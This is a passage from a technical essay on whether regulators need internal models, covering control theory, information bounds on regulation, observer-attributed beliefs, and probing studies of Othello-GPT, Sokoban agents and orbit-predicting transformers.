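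Van Gelder contrasted Watt's governor with an imaginary computing governor that measures the engine's speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates a new valve setting and then adjusts the valve. Watt's governor has no such sequence of steps, because the arm angle and the engine speed affect each other continuously. Van Gelder suggested that thinking might be more like Watt's governor than like a digital computer. He also denied that the arm angle represents the engine's speed, since one can explain the whole machine without treating the angle as a representation. William Bechtel replied that the angle does represent the speed.

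Bechtel may be right that the governor's arm angle represents the engine's speed, but the governor doesn't need a predictive model for that to be true. The angle would indicate the present speed, as a thermometer indicates the present temperature. It gives no information about what the engine would do with the valve in another position.

The governor also can't hold the engine at a constant speed when the load changes. Under a heavier load the engine needs more steam, so the valve has to stay further open. This requires the arms to hang lower, which they do only if the engine runs more slowly. This lasting error comes from proportional control, and adding integral control removes it.

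Brooks's position was less extreme than the slogan. He objected to central models that a separate planner consults, but accepted that parts of a robot might contain partial models. Toto, another robot from his laboratory, built a map of landmarks and used it to find its way between them. The map was a network of small units, each of which passed on directions to its neighbours. Brooks said some navigation tasks might need a map but many would not, and he regarded the future of the approach as an empirical question.

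### How much information regulation needs

Even a regulator that stores nothing has to get information from the world. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a bound on how much. Let X be the state of a system before the controller acts and X′ its state afterwards, so the entropy removed is H(X) − H(X′). An *open-loop* controller acts without regard to X, and a *closed-loop* controller acts on a reading C. The bound is

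ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C)

ΔH_open is the most entropy that any open-loop action can remove, from any starting distribution. I(X; C) is the *mutual information*, H(X) − H(X|C), which measures how much the reading reduces uncertainty about the state. Each bit of mutual information therefore lets the controller remove at most one bit of entropy beyond ΔH_open.

The proof can be short. Once the reading has a particular value c, the controller's action is fixed, so it can remove at most ΔH_open from the uncertainty that remains. Averaging over the readings gives

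H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − ΔH_open

The final entropy H(X′) is at least H(X′|C), because learning C cannot increase uncertainty on average. Replacing H(X|C) with H(X) − I(X; C) and rearranging gives the bound. Ashby's law of requisite variety has a similar form, but it applies only where no fixed response absorbs any of the disturbance. Touchette and Lloyd's bound also covers passive absorption, such as by thick walls, because ΔH_open includes it.

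Suppose a system consists of one random bit, and a device reads it with a 10% chance of error. The device flips the bit if the reading is 1 and otherwise leaves it alone. The bit ends up as 0 whenever the reading was correct, which is nine times in ten, so its entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.469, a reduction of 0.531 bits. The reading carries 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits of information about the original bit. Blind flipping never lowers the entropy, so ΔH_open is zero and the device achieves exactly the maximum reduction. It needs no memory, and it can discard the reading as soon as it has acted.

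A device can also waste information. If the original bit is 1 nine times in ten, its entropy is 0.469 bits before the device acts. Afterwards the bit is 1 one time in ten, so its entropy is still 0.469 bits. The device has not reduced the entropy, even though its reading carries 0.211 bits of information about the original bit.

Controlling some systems requires a continuous supply of information. Touchette and Lloyd apply their bound to chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow. If the uncertainty about a system's position doubles at every step, the controller needs at least one new bit per step to keep the uncertainty constant. Without new measurements, the controller would soon lose track of the system.

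### Whether these bits are modelling

*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, an introduction to the theorem, defines modelling as mutual information between action and environment. It contrasts earplugs, which block noise without responding to it, with noise-cancelling headphones, which detect the incoming sound and produce its inverse. The headphones' output has high mutual information with the noise, so by this definition they model it. The post acknowledges that mutual information is not sufficient for a world model, but suggests it is probably necessary.

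By this definition, the bit-flipping device has done 0.531 bits of modelling. "Sensing" would be a better word, because the device only reads the present state and gives one fixed response to each value. The theorem also applies wherever the information comes from, so a regulator could work out the state from a stored model or measure it directly. The bound is therefore at least as compatible with Brooks's view as with the belief in internal models.

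A game in the same post illustrates another weakness. A computer picks one of the 32 five-bit strings at random, and a player submits a string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise, it outputs the string it picked. The player tries to make the output as predictable as possible, and may see some or all of the computer's bits before choosing. The post gives the results for a player who sees none, one, two or all five of the bits, and the same method gives the results for three and four. The last column shows the minimum amount of information that the theorem can prove the player had.

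| Bits seen | Entropy of output | Entropy removed | Information proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

A player who sees three bits does far better than any blind player of the same game, but the theorem proves nothing about that player because ΔH_open covers every possible starting distribution. If the computer chose only between 00000 and 11111, with equal probability, a blind player could remove a whole bit by always submitting 11111. ΔH_open is therefore 1 bit, even though blind play removes only 0.06 bits in the actual game. Using the theorem to detect sensing, let alone modelling, would miss many cases.

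A different problem with Ruffini's theorem about interacting programs is that it doesn't require the regulator to observe anything, and its proof is the same whether or not the regulator uses feedback. The theorem holds because a simple record is unlikely to have come from a complex world and an unrelated regulator.

A regulator can shorten the record by many bits (Δ) while sharing little information (M) with the system it regulates. Ruffini's inference that M is unlikely to fall far below Δ therefore doesn't follow. Imagine a machine that prints 10,000 random bits unless something holds down its mute button. A regulator that just holds down the button makes Δ about 10,000, yet it shares almost no information with the machine. The theorem correctly gives each such machine a tiny probability, about 1 in 2^10,000. But there are 2^10,000 of these machines, one for each sequence of bits, and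 their total probability does not shrink as Δ grows.

### The same information with opposite results

LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, consider a regulator that has to match an unpredictable challenge, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The challenge affects a sensor, the sensor determines an action, and the action produces a response. The regulator succeeds if the response equals the challenge. If it fails with probability ε, and ε is less than one half, each of these three links must carry at least

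1 − h(ε)

bits of information, where h(ε) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. The response must carry that much information about the challenge, and a chain cannot deliver more information than its weakest link carries.

The conditions exclude easy cases in which the regulator can predict the challenge, the challenge has another route to the response, or a single response works for both challenges. An airport that can achieve the best result by ploughing every morning is an example of the last case, and it needs no information.

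LuValle and colleagues then show that information is not enough. They give the three links error rates of 10%, 5% and 10%, so the links carry 0.531, 0.714 and 0.531 bits. A regulator that responds correctly to the sensor's reading succeeds 78.8% of the time. For that success rate, the theorem requires at least 0.255 bits per link, which all three links exceed. A second regulator, identical except that it always takes the opposite action, has the same information at every link but succeeds only 21.2% of the time. Tossing a coin would succeed half the time. Their simulations, with 100,000 challenges for each regulator, gave the same percentages.

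The bit-flipping device can go wrong in the same way. If it flips the bit when the reading is 0, it still removes 0.531 bits of entropy, but somebody who wanted a 0 gets one only 10% of the time.

The bad regulator acts in the wrong direction, like the cold store's cooler when it is wired backwards. For a single cooler, the direction of the effect is one bit of information about the regulated system. A regulator with ten controls that each affect ten outcomes might need a hundred such bits. That is still much less information than a predictive model would need, because the model would also have to give the size and probability of each effect.

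### The problem of delay

The regulators that Brooks and van Gelder admired detect their errors almost at once and can usually correct them. Herbert could reach for a can again if it missed. This fits the proof by Richens and colleagues that agents with only immediate goals don't need transition probabilities. Feedback works less well when errors take a long time to show.

Take the cold store's integral controller, but suppose each temperature reading arrives d steps late. Against a constant disturbance, the error follows

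y(t+1) = y(t) − k y(t−d)

where k is the fraction of the measured error that the controller corrects at each step. With no delay and k = 1, an error of 10 degrees disappears after one step. With a delay of one step and the same k, the errors are 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10, 10 and so on for ever. By the time the controller receives a reading it has already acted on an older one, so it corrects the same error twice.

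The error dies away only if k is above zero and below

2 sin( π / (2(2d + 1)) )

At this limit, the error swings without growing or shrinking. Writing the swing as y(t) = e^(iθt) turns the equation into k = e^(iθd)(1 − e^(iθ)). The right-hand side has size 2 sin(θ/2) and angle θd + θ/2 − π/2. Since k is a positive number, the angle must be zero, so the slowest swing has θ = π/(2d + 1). Putting this θ into 2 sin(θ/2) gives the limit. Each swing takes 2π/θ, or 4d + 2, steps.

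| Delay d, in steps | Upper limit of k | Length of one swing at the limit, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.618 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.285 | 22 |
| 10 | 0.149 | 42 |

With a delay of ten steps, the controller has to correct less than 15% of the measured error at each step. To avoid overshooting altogether, it has to correct no more than about 3.5%. At that rate, it takes 48 steps to bring a sudden error of 10 degrees below 1 degree.

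A small predictive model makes the controller much faster. Suppose the controller stores its last ten corrections and one number for how much a unit of cooling changes the temperature. It can then estimate the present error by adding the expected effects of those corrections to the old reading. If the estimate is right, the controller can use k = 1 again, and the error is gone by the eleventh step, just after the first reading of it arrives. The Smith predictor uses the same idea. The stored number has to be roughly right. If the true effect of a unit of cooling is more than twice that number, the errors grow.

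Delay matters even more if an error grows by itself, as a fire or an infection does. If the error would grow by a factor of a at each step without intervention, and readings arrive d steps late, a controller that acts in proportion to its latest reading can bring the error under control only if a is less than 1 + 1/d. With a delay of ten steps, no strength of correction works against an error that grows by more than 10% per step. Weak corrections let the error keep growing, and corrections strong enough to prevent that cause growing swings.

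Irreversible damage is a separate problem. Ashby defended error control by arguing that small errors supply the information that prevents large ones. This assumes that small errors come first and that the regulator survives them. If vaccines in a cold store spoil after one warm night, feedback can save the next batch only after the first has been lost.

A system doesn't always need a predictive model to act before damage occurs. Nerves in a cow's skin detect a cold wind and trigger heat production before the cow is harmed. Natural selection could build this connection because cold winds had chilled so many of the cow's ancestors. Neither evolution nor trial and error has had the chance to build such a connection for an unprecedented threat.

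Feedback can work even against a disturbance that nobody has met before. A thermostat, for example, can correct for a new cause of cold as long as the heater is strong enough and the room cools slowly. A regulator needs prediction when the disturbance is new and the first visible error would come too late to correct. It then has to compare actions that nobody has tried in that situation, which requires an estimate of what each would do. That estimate may well be wrong, because the model has not been tested in that situation either, so a sensible designer would still keep the feedback.

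## Models as an observer's interpretation

Virgo and colleagues proved that an observer can interpret any good regulator, however simple, as having a model of its surroundings. A version of the claim in Conant and Ashby's title can therefore hold even for robots and animals that manage without predictions, which look like counterexamples. But the model is partly the observer's interpretation, and it may be trivial.

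### A thermostat with beliefs

Suppose a room's temperature can be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, and its owner wants it to stay between 1 and 3. The thermostat has two internal states. In state H it heats the room by one degree per step, and in state C it cools the room by one degree per step, though the temperature never goes below 0 or above 4. After each step the thermostat reads the new temperature. It switches to C if the reading is 3 or more, switches to H if the reading is 1 or less, and otherwise stays in its current state.

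Virgo and colleagues describe such cases using pairs of a regulator state and a state of its surroundings. The *good set* contains every pair that counts as success. Here it has six pairs, since the thermostat can be in either of its two states at each of the temperatures 1, 2 and 3. A *regulating set* is a non-empty part of the good set that the system never leaves once inside. A regulator is good if at least one regulating set exists.

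Two of the six good pairs cannot belong to a regulating set. A thermostat in state H at 3 degrees heats the room to 4, and one in state C at 1 degree cools it to 0. The other four pairs lead to one another in a loop:

| State and temperature | Action | New temperature | New state |
|---|---|---|---|
| H, 1 | heat | 2 | H |
| H, 2 | heat | 3 | C |
| C, 3 | cool | 2 | C |
| C, 2 | cool | 1 | H |

These four pairs are therefore a regulating set, in which state H occurs only with temperatures of 1 and 2, and state C only with 2 and 3. An observer may say that the thermostat "believes" the temperature is 1 or 2 while it is heating, and 2 or 3 while it is cooling.

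Such an assignment meets the condition for an attributed model if, after each action and reading, the new belief includes every temperature that could have followed from the old one. Virgo and colleagues then call it a *consistent belief map*.

The thermostat passes this test. Heating from a temperature of 1 or 2 gives 2 or 3. If the reading is 2, the thermostat stays in H, and the belief for H, "1 or 2", is true. If the reading is 3, it switches to C, and the belief for C, "2 or 3", is true. Cooling from 2 or 3 gives 1 or 2. A reading of 1 switches the thermostat to H and a reading of 2 leaves it in C, and the new belief is again true in both cases. The definition sets no condition for readings that the old belief rules out, such as a 4 after heating from 1 or 2.

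Someone who had just seen a reading of 2 would know the temperature, but the belief assigned to state H still allows for 1. Virgo and colleagues allow such information to be lost, because a regulator may not need the exact temperature, but they do not allow a true belief to lead to a false one. If an observer claimed that H meant "exactly 1", that belief would become false after one step, when the room is at 2 and the thermostat is still in H.

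These beliefs are less limited than those Baltieri and colleagues found in the internal model principle. They overlap, since both include 2, and the readings help determine which belief comes next.

### Why the proof is short

The theorem also needs a description of the regulator's goal. For each internal state x, let φ(x) be the set of outside states that would satisfy the goal, and let ψ(x) be the set that the regulator supposedly believes possible. Virgo and colleagues call a regulator good from its own point of view if its beliefs update consistently, at least one internal state has a non-empty belief, and ψ(x) always lies inside φ(x), meaning that the regulator always believes its goal is satisfied.

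Given a good set G and a regulating set R, the observer can define

ψ(x) = { y : (x, y) ∈ R } and φ(x) = { y : (x, y) ∈ G }

The main theorem is that a regulator is good with respect to these two sets if and only if it is good from its own point of view, given these beliefs and goals and with its real surroundings as its model.

The proof is short because the beliefs are the regulating set R, sorted by the regulator's internal state, and the goals are the good set G, sorted in the same way. R is non-empty exactly when some belief is non-empty, and R lies inside G exactly when every belief lies inside the corresponding goal. The system never leaves R if every pair (x, y) in R leads to a pair (x′, y′) in R. By the definition of ψ, this is the consistency condition on updating, which requires that whenever y is among the possibilities believed in state x, y′ is among those believed in state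 x′.

The theorem therefore restates in terms of belief the claim that a regulator works. This conclusion is modest, but it needs far weaker assumptions than the theorem's predecessors did. The regulator doesn't have to be optimal, free of needless randomness in Conant and Ashby's sense, or able to see the whole state of its surroundings. The theorem does assume that time moves in steps and that nothing happens by chance, and Virgo and colleagues say that it is not obvious how to extend it to include chance.

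This account also covers regulators that regulate themselves. A cow's good set would restrict its blood temperature but not the weather. An observer would still attribute beliefs about the weather to the cow, so even an animal that only maintains itself has a model of its environment in this sense.

### What the observer chooses

The observer decides what to treat as the regulator, what its goal is, and which regulating set to use. If somebody wires the thermostat backwards, so that it cools in H and heats in C, the room ends up stuck at 0 or 4, and no regulating set exists for the range from 1 to 3. But an observer who thought the device was meant to keep the room at 0 could call it a good regulator and credit it with the true belief that the temperature is 0.

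Virgo and colleagues took this approach from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett described the *intentional stance*, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He pointed out that a thermostat's mechanism could equally well control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. If the two-state thermostat were attached to a pump, it would have the same beliefs, but about a water level. Under the theorem, the observer can, but need not, use the real surroundings as the regulator's model.

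Observers can also interpret the same machine as having quite different beliefs about the same thing. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) describes a machine that counts occurrences of each of two observations. Suppose it has counted seven heads and five tails. One observer can interpret it as estimating the bias of an unknown coin. If all biases were equally likely at the start, its estimate is now a 57% chance of heads. Another observer can interpret it as choosing between a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and one that does so 40% of the time. If those were equally likely at the start, it is now 69% sure of the first coin. Both interpretations are consistent, and only something outside the machine, such as its designer's intention, could settle which is correct.

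The goal an observer attributes to an agent can also affect the beliefs the observer attributes to it. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) gives the example of an agent that wants to succeed at least once. On its first step, it succeeds nine times out of ten and enters situation X. Otherwise it fails and enters situation Y. It cannot tell which situation it is in. Action A would bring success in X, and action B would bring success in Y. The agent should always choose B, because if it is in X it has already succeeded. An observer can therefore interpret the agent as certain that it is in Y, although it is usually in X.

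The *free energy principle*, associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, is another way to attribute beliefs to physical systems. It is roughly the claim that the internal states of anything that persists can be read as encoding probabilities for the states outside it. Virgo and colleagues began partly by trying to remove the approximations and technical assumptions from a 2019 version of the principle. In that version, the map from internal states to external ones comes from the system's steady state, much as their belief map comes from a regulating set. They don't know whether the two approaches are precisely connected.

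However, Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, note that the original work on the principle derives a system's model from its actual environment, so the model cannot differ from that environment. In their approach, a system can reason consistently from a wrong model. McGregor and colleagues add that work on the principle tends to look for one privileged set of beliefs, whereas they consider all possible sets.

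### Doorstops and detectives

A doorstop holds a door open without sensing anything or changing. Since it has only one internal state, it can be assigned only one belief, that the world is in the regulating set. That belief is always true, so by the theorem the doorstop has a model. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial because it doesn't depend on the doorstop's state, and they see no need to take it seriously.

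They contrast it with a detective who looks for clues, questions witnesses and rules out suspects. Two suitable yes-or-no clues might narrow the detective's belief from four suspects to two, and then to one. In this case, the attributed model describes what the detective actually knows.

One objection is that a notion of "model" that covers doorstops explains very little. Thobani's stricter definition, under which an agent has to use a model to make predictions, would exclude both the doorstop and the two-state thermostat. McGregor and colleagues strengthen the objection by proving that, for any deterministic behaviour, some combination of goal and beliefs makes that behaviour the only optimal one. The observer just has to attribute the belief that any departure from the behaviour would mean permanent failure. They doubt that such a belief would ever be a useful explanation, and they admit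 that their theory cannot yet distinguish better attributions from worse ones.

Virgo and colleagues reply that any theorem of the form "every good regulator has a model" must account for doorstops as well as detectives. Regulators differ in how *intertwined* they are with their environment. A doorstop relies almost entirely on the environment's own behaviour, while a detective succeeds through a long exchange between their thoughts and the world outside. Braitenberg's vehicles and Beer's agents fall in between.

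They do not offer a measure of intertwinedness. One candidate is the information that the regulator's internal state carries about its surroundings, which is zero for the doorstop. In the thermostat's loop, the temperature is 2 half the time, 1 a quarter of the time and 3 a quarter of the time, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. Once we know whether the thermostat is in H or C, two equally likely temperatures remain. Their entropy is 1 bit, so the state carries half a bit. A detective who has found the culprit among four equally likely suspects has 2 bits. The measure ranks the three in the right order, but an accurate thermometer would score higher than the thermostat, so the measure would not separate modelling from sensing.

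Dennett had faced almost the same objection, about a lectern rather than a doorstop. Someone could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and so correctly predict that it will not move. Dennett answered that attributing beliefs and desires to a lectern gives us no predictions we didn't already have, whereas attributing them to people does. Someone who hears a woman on the telephone ask her husband to pick up wine on his way home with his boss can predict that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. A physicist would need an enormous calculation to predict this from the motions of particles. For Dennett, adopting this stance is a choice, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact.

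Biehl and Virgo replace this test of predictive success with a test of consistency, which the lectern passes. I think this is the main weakness of the 2025 theorem as an account of models. To derive a regulator's beliefs from its regulating set, the observer must already know how the regulator and its surroundings behave together, so the beliefs add no predictions. They become useful when the observer knows less. For instance, someone who has seen the same clues as the detective may be able to guess whom the detective will question next without knowing anything about the detective's brain.

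Dennett also explains how richer connections to the world leave fewer ways to interpret a system. His thermostat could be given an eye that can recognise shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the job of buying its own fuel. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do. It could no longer regulate a water tank, for example, and eventually the only practical interpretation is that its beliefs are about the heat in the room. On this view, the difference between a thermostat and a person is very large but still one of degree.

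Stricter consistency requirements also exclude more interpretations. In 2021, Virgo and colleagues required beliefs with exact probabilities that follow Bayes' theorem. They found that a finite machine has only trivial interpretations of this kind if it is so noisy that any state could follow any other, whatever the input.

The doorstop example also counts against a more ambitious use of the 1970 theorem. According to *From Maps to Metabolism*, some people argue that a machine able to regulate its environment must contain a model, and that containing one is enough for some form of cognition or experience. If a model attributed by an observer were enough, a doorstop would also have some form of cognition or experience.

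### Whether design must start with a model

Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should begin by building a model. Under the 2025 theorem, an observer can interpret any working regulator as having a model, however its designer arrived at it. For example, a carpenter can cut a wedge that holds a door open without first modelling the door, and an observer can attribute beliefs to the wedge afterwards.

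A designer who wants to prove in advance that a regulator will work needs some predictive knowledge of the system, even if the regulator doesn't. To check the thermostat's regulating set, for example, the designer has to know what heating does to the room at 1 and 2 degrees and what cooling does at 2 and 3, which is a small part of a predictive model.

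## What trained neural networks show

Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of a sufficiently competent agent contain a predictive model, but not that the agent uses it. People who believe in internal models expect the agent to use it, at least if it can do many different things, while those who believe in feedback expect to find mostly habits, meaning trained responses to the agent's current observations. Neural networks are well suited to testing this because researchers can record every number inside one while it runs, change some of them and run it again.

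### Reading and altering activations

A network turns its input into an output through a series of layers, and the numbers each layer passes on are its *activations*. A *probe* is a small separate program trained to predict some fact about the world from these activations. Suppose a network steers a robot vacuum cleaner using camera images. If a probe can read the robot's position on the floor plan from the activations, they contain that information. Most probes are linear, meaning they only add up the activations with fixed weights, because a more complicated probe might compute the position itself rather than read it from the activations.

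*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) points out that a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses what the probe reads. Testing for use requires an *intervention*, in which the researcher changes the activations to indicate a different position and checks whether the robot steers as if it were there. The change should affect little besides the targeted information. Another kind of test uses only behaviour. If two histories lead to the same situation, the network's predictions after them should agree, even on new tasks.

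*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* turns probing and intervention into a definition. Let w be the state of the world and α(w) the input that the network receives. Let f₁ be the first part of the network, which turns the input into activations. The activations contain a world model if, for every w,

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

Here φ(w) is a simplified description of the world, such as a position on a floor plan, and g is the probe. Both functions have to be simple, since otherwise any activations would count as a model of something. Three further conditions exclude trivial cases:

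- *Learned.* No equally simple function gets φ(w) straight from the input. If the camera printed the robot's coordinates in a corner of each image, finding them inside the network would mean little.
- *Emergent.* No equally simple function gets φ(w) from the output. A network that has to report its position obviously contains it.
- *Causal.* Some aspect of the output depends on φ(w) as the activations represent it, so changing the activations changes that aspect in a predictable way.

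The first condition is easy to violate by accident. For many systems with n changing quantities, 2n + 1 successive readings of one quantity are generally enough to determine the others. A network that merely stored recent readings could therefore appear to have reconstructed the whole system.

The definition deliberately leaves out the effects of actions, so it requires less than a predictive model. If φ(w) determines the network's whole output, the network is a mapping model in Conant and Ashby's sense, and an identifiable part of it represents the system's state. The definition is stricter than the extraction theorems in another way, because a printed table that gives the next board for every possible game of noughts and crosses does not count as having a model, even though it predicts perfectly.

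### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs that it traps in a line. In 2022 Kenneth Li and others trained a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, to continue lists of Othello moves. It had about 25 million adjustable parameters and learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, without being given the rules or shown a board.

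*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that probes could recover the whole board from the network's activations. When the researchers edited this internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board instead of the real one. Their probes were nonlinear, however, so the probes might have computed the board themselves rather than read it from the network. In 2023 Neel Nanda and others found that linear probes are enough if they label each disc "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. The network represented the board from the point of view of whoever was about to move.

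More recent work supports the result. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained single networks on pairs of games with different rules. In one variant, a move flips only the two end discs of a trapped line. Probes trained on one game's boards could edit the other game's boards almost as well as that game's own probes. Another network learned both ordinary Othello and the same game with scrambled names for the squares. When Chawla and colleagues fed it games in the ordinary notation and applied one fixed rotation to its activations partway through, it predicted the legal moves in the scrambled notation almost perfectly. The network's internal board is therefore not tied to the particular symbols it reads.

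*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that the network first updates its representation of the board and then computes which moves are legal. This supports the claim that the network represents the present state and acts on it, apparently without looking ahead. An observer could get a predictive model from the network by adding one more move to the list of moves and reading the new board, but the network doesn't need to do this itself.

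Someone who thinks feedback is enough can reasonably reply that Othello-GPT has to reconstruct the board because its input doesn't include it. Brooks's robots could sense the world again whenever they needed to, and a network that received the current board with each move would not need to keep track of it. Othello-GPT also has no goal, so it isn't a regulator.

The internal board is also less reliable than the probes suggest. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the probability the network gives to illegal moves rises during a game and reaches 7.1% by move 58. They also describe earlier work on a version trained on championship games, which would predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same board. When the testers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. Random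 games cover far more of the possible boards than expert games do, which may be why training on them produces a more coherent model.

### Planning in Sokoban

The puzzle game Sokoban is closer to regulation, because the player acts, has a goal and can see the whole board. The player must push four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes cannot be pulled, so pushing one into the wrong corner makes the level unwinnable.

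Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that had learned a box-pushing game by a model-free method over 250 million moves. Its memory is laid out like the board, with 32 activations per square in each of three layers, and it runs three rounds of computation before each move. They trained linear probes on these activations to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The probes did far better than others that received only the board, so the activations contained information about what the agent was going to do. They then made the agent stand still for its first five moves, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation. Over those rounds, the plan read by the probes predicted the agent's later actions more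 accurately.

To test whether the agent follows this plan, the researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The agent takes the short route by default. The researchers altered its activations to mean "never" along the short route and to point towards the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, and how often it did so after random changes of similar size.

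| Layer altered | Agent's route: probe-based change | Agent's route: random change | Box's route: probe-based change | Box's route: random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random changes varied widely between sets, but in layer 3 the difference is hard to dismiss for either route.

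These experiments show that the agent has a plan and follows it, but a plan is only a list of intended moves. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined how a similar agent makes its plans. The agent's memory has 96 *channels*, each holding one number per square. The researchers identified 59 that store planned paths, most of them for movement in a single direction. Erasing the contents of these 59 channels at each step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, whereas erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. The number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut the share solved by 41.3%.

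The connections between these channels contain part of a predictive model. If the channel for "push right" is active at one square, the connections activate it at the next square to the right, which is where the push would take the box. These activations form paths that grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet. Walls produce negative activations that stop a path and spread back along it, so the agent abandons a blocked route. When Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened the connections by a factor of 1.4, the agent solved a level on a 40 × 40 board, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. They found the same kinds of connection in four other separately trained networks.

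The Sokoban result is the best evidence so far that model-free training can give an agent a predictive model that it uses. The model is partial and contains no probabilities, but Sokoban doesn't require them because each push has only one possible outcome.

Someone who thinks most regulation needs only feedback, not a model, could reply that a model is to be expected in Sokoban. The game is nearly the worst case for feedback, because the first visible mistake may be impossible to undo. The network's design also made it easier to learn where a push leads, because its memory was already laid out like the board, with connections between neighbouring squares. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

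### Orbits without gravity

Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that had learned to predict orbits would also have learned Newton's law. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, so 1 is a perfect score.)

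They then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet, and used a search program to find a formula that fitted its predictions. Newton's formula is m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not involve the distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave the correct law every time.

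Vafa and colleagues also applied a more general test to networks trained on Othello. They gave every possible board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network briefly on a few labelled games, and checked how it labelled others. A network that represents games by their boards should give the same label to two games that have reached the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer that had already learned Othello scored 0.70 on this measure, no better than one that had not. It scored 0.62 on giving different labels to different boards, while the transformer that had not learned Othello scored 0.84. Some other types of network improved on the first measure after Othello training, but all scored well below 1.

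A network can contain the board without relying on it when it learns something new, so this result need not contradict the finding that a probe can read the board. Vafa and colleagues found that the networks tended to treat two boards alike if they allowed the same legal moves. When they trained one type of network to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right one. The original training had rewarded only legal moves, so it gave the networks little incentive to distinguish those boards. This fits Nayebi's point that no theorem can guarantee that an agent will make distinctions its tasks never test.

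*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) partly overturned the result about orbits. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given the network each bin as a separate symbol, so at the start of training it had no information that bin 3,500 was next to bin 3,501. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned only a rough map of space, with an R² of 0.86. This is too rough for calculating distances reliably, let alone a force that depends on them.

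They therefore gave a new network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. They also varied how many past positions the network received. The table shows how well linear probes could recover the force on the planet and the shape of its orbit.

| Positions visible | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
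| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

When given a long history of positions, the network fitted an ellipse to them and continued the curve, as Kepler might have done. With only two positions, it calculated forces, as in Newton's theory. Transformers can therefore learn either model, and the designer's choices largely determine which one they learn.

The force result is less surprising than it looks. If the time step Δt is short, the next position is roughly

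2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t) Δt²

where r(t) is the planet's position and a(t) is its acceleration, which is proportional to the force. Anyone who has the two input positions and an accurate prediction of the third can therefore get the direction and strength of the force by simple arithmetic. A network that predicts well from two positions can hardly avoid containing it, so the result comes close to failing the "emergent" condition.

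The orbit networks also lack a predictive model in Richens and colleagues' sense, because their data contain no actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* makes the same distinction between passive models, which learn regularities from observation, and models that predict how the environment responds to an action.

These experiments give some support to those who favor feedback, since near-perfect performance did not require the law of gravity. Liu and colleagues' ellipse-fitting network even predicted distant positions more accurately than the one that calculated forces. But the experiments tested prediction and involved no steering. If a spacecraft fires its engine, an ellipse fitted to its earlier positions no longer applies. A controller that could only fit ellipses would have to wait for new positions to determine the engine's effect, while one that used the force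 law and the engine's thrust could calculate the new path before firing.

### Experiments that could settle the question

All these networks have narrow tasks, but the argument for models is strongest for agents with many goals. Letcher and colleagues recovered models from the Q-values of agents with several goals and found that better agents contained more accurate models, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In a simulated task of driving a car up a hill, agents trained on position goals contained nearly the same models as agents trained on speed goals. Neither result shows that the agents use these models.

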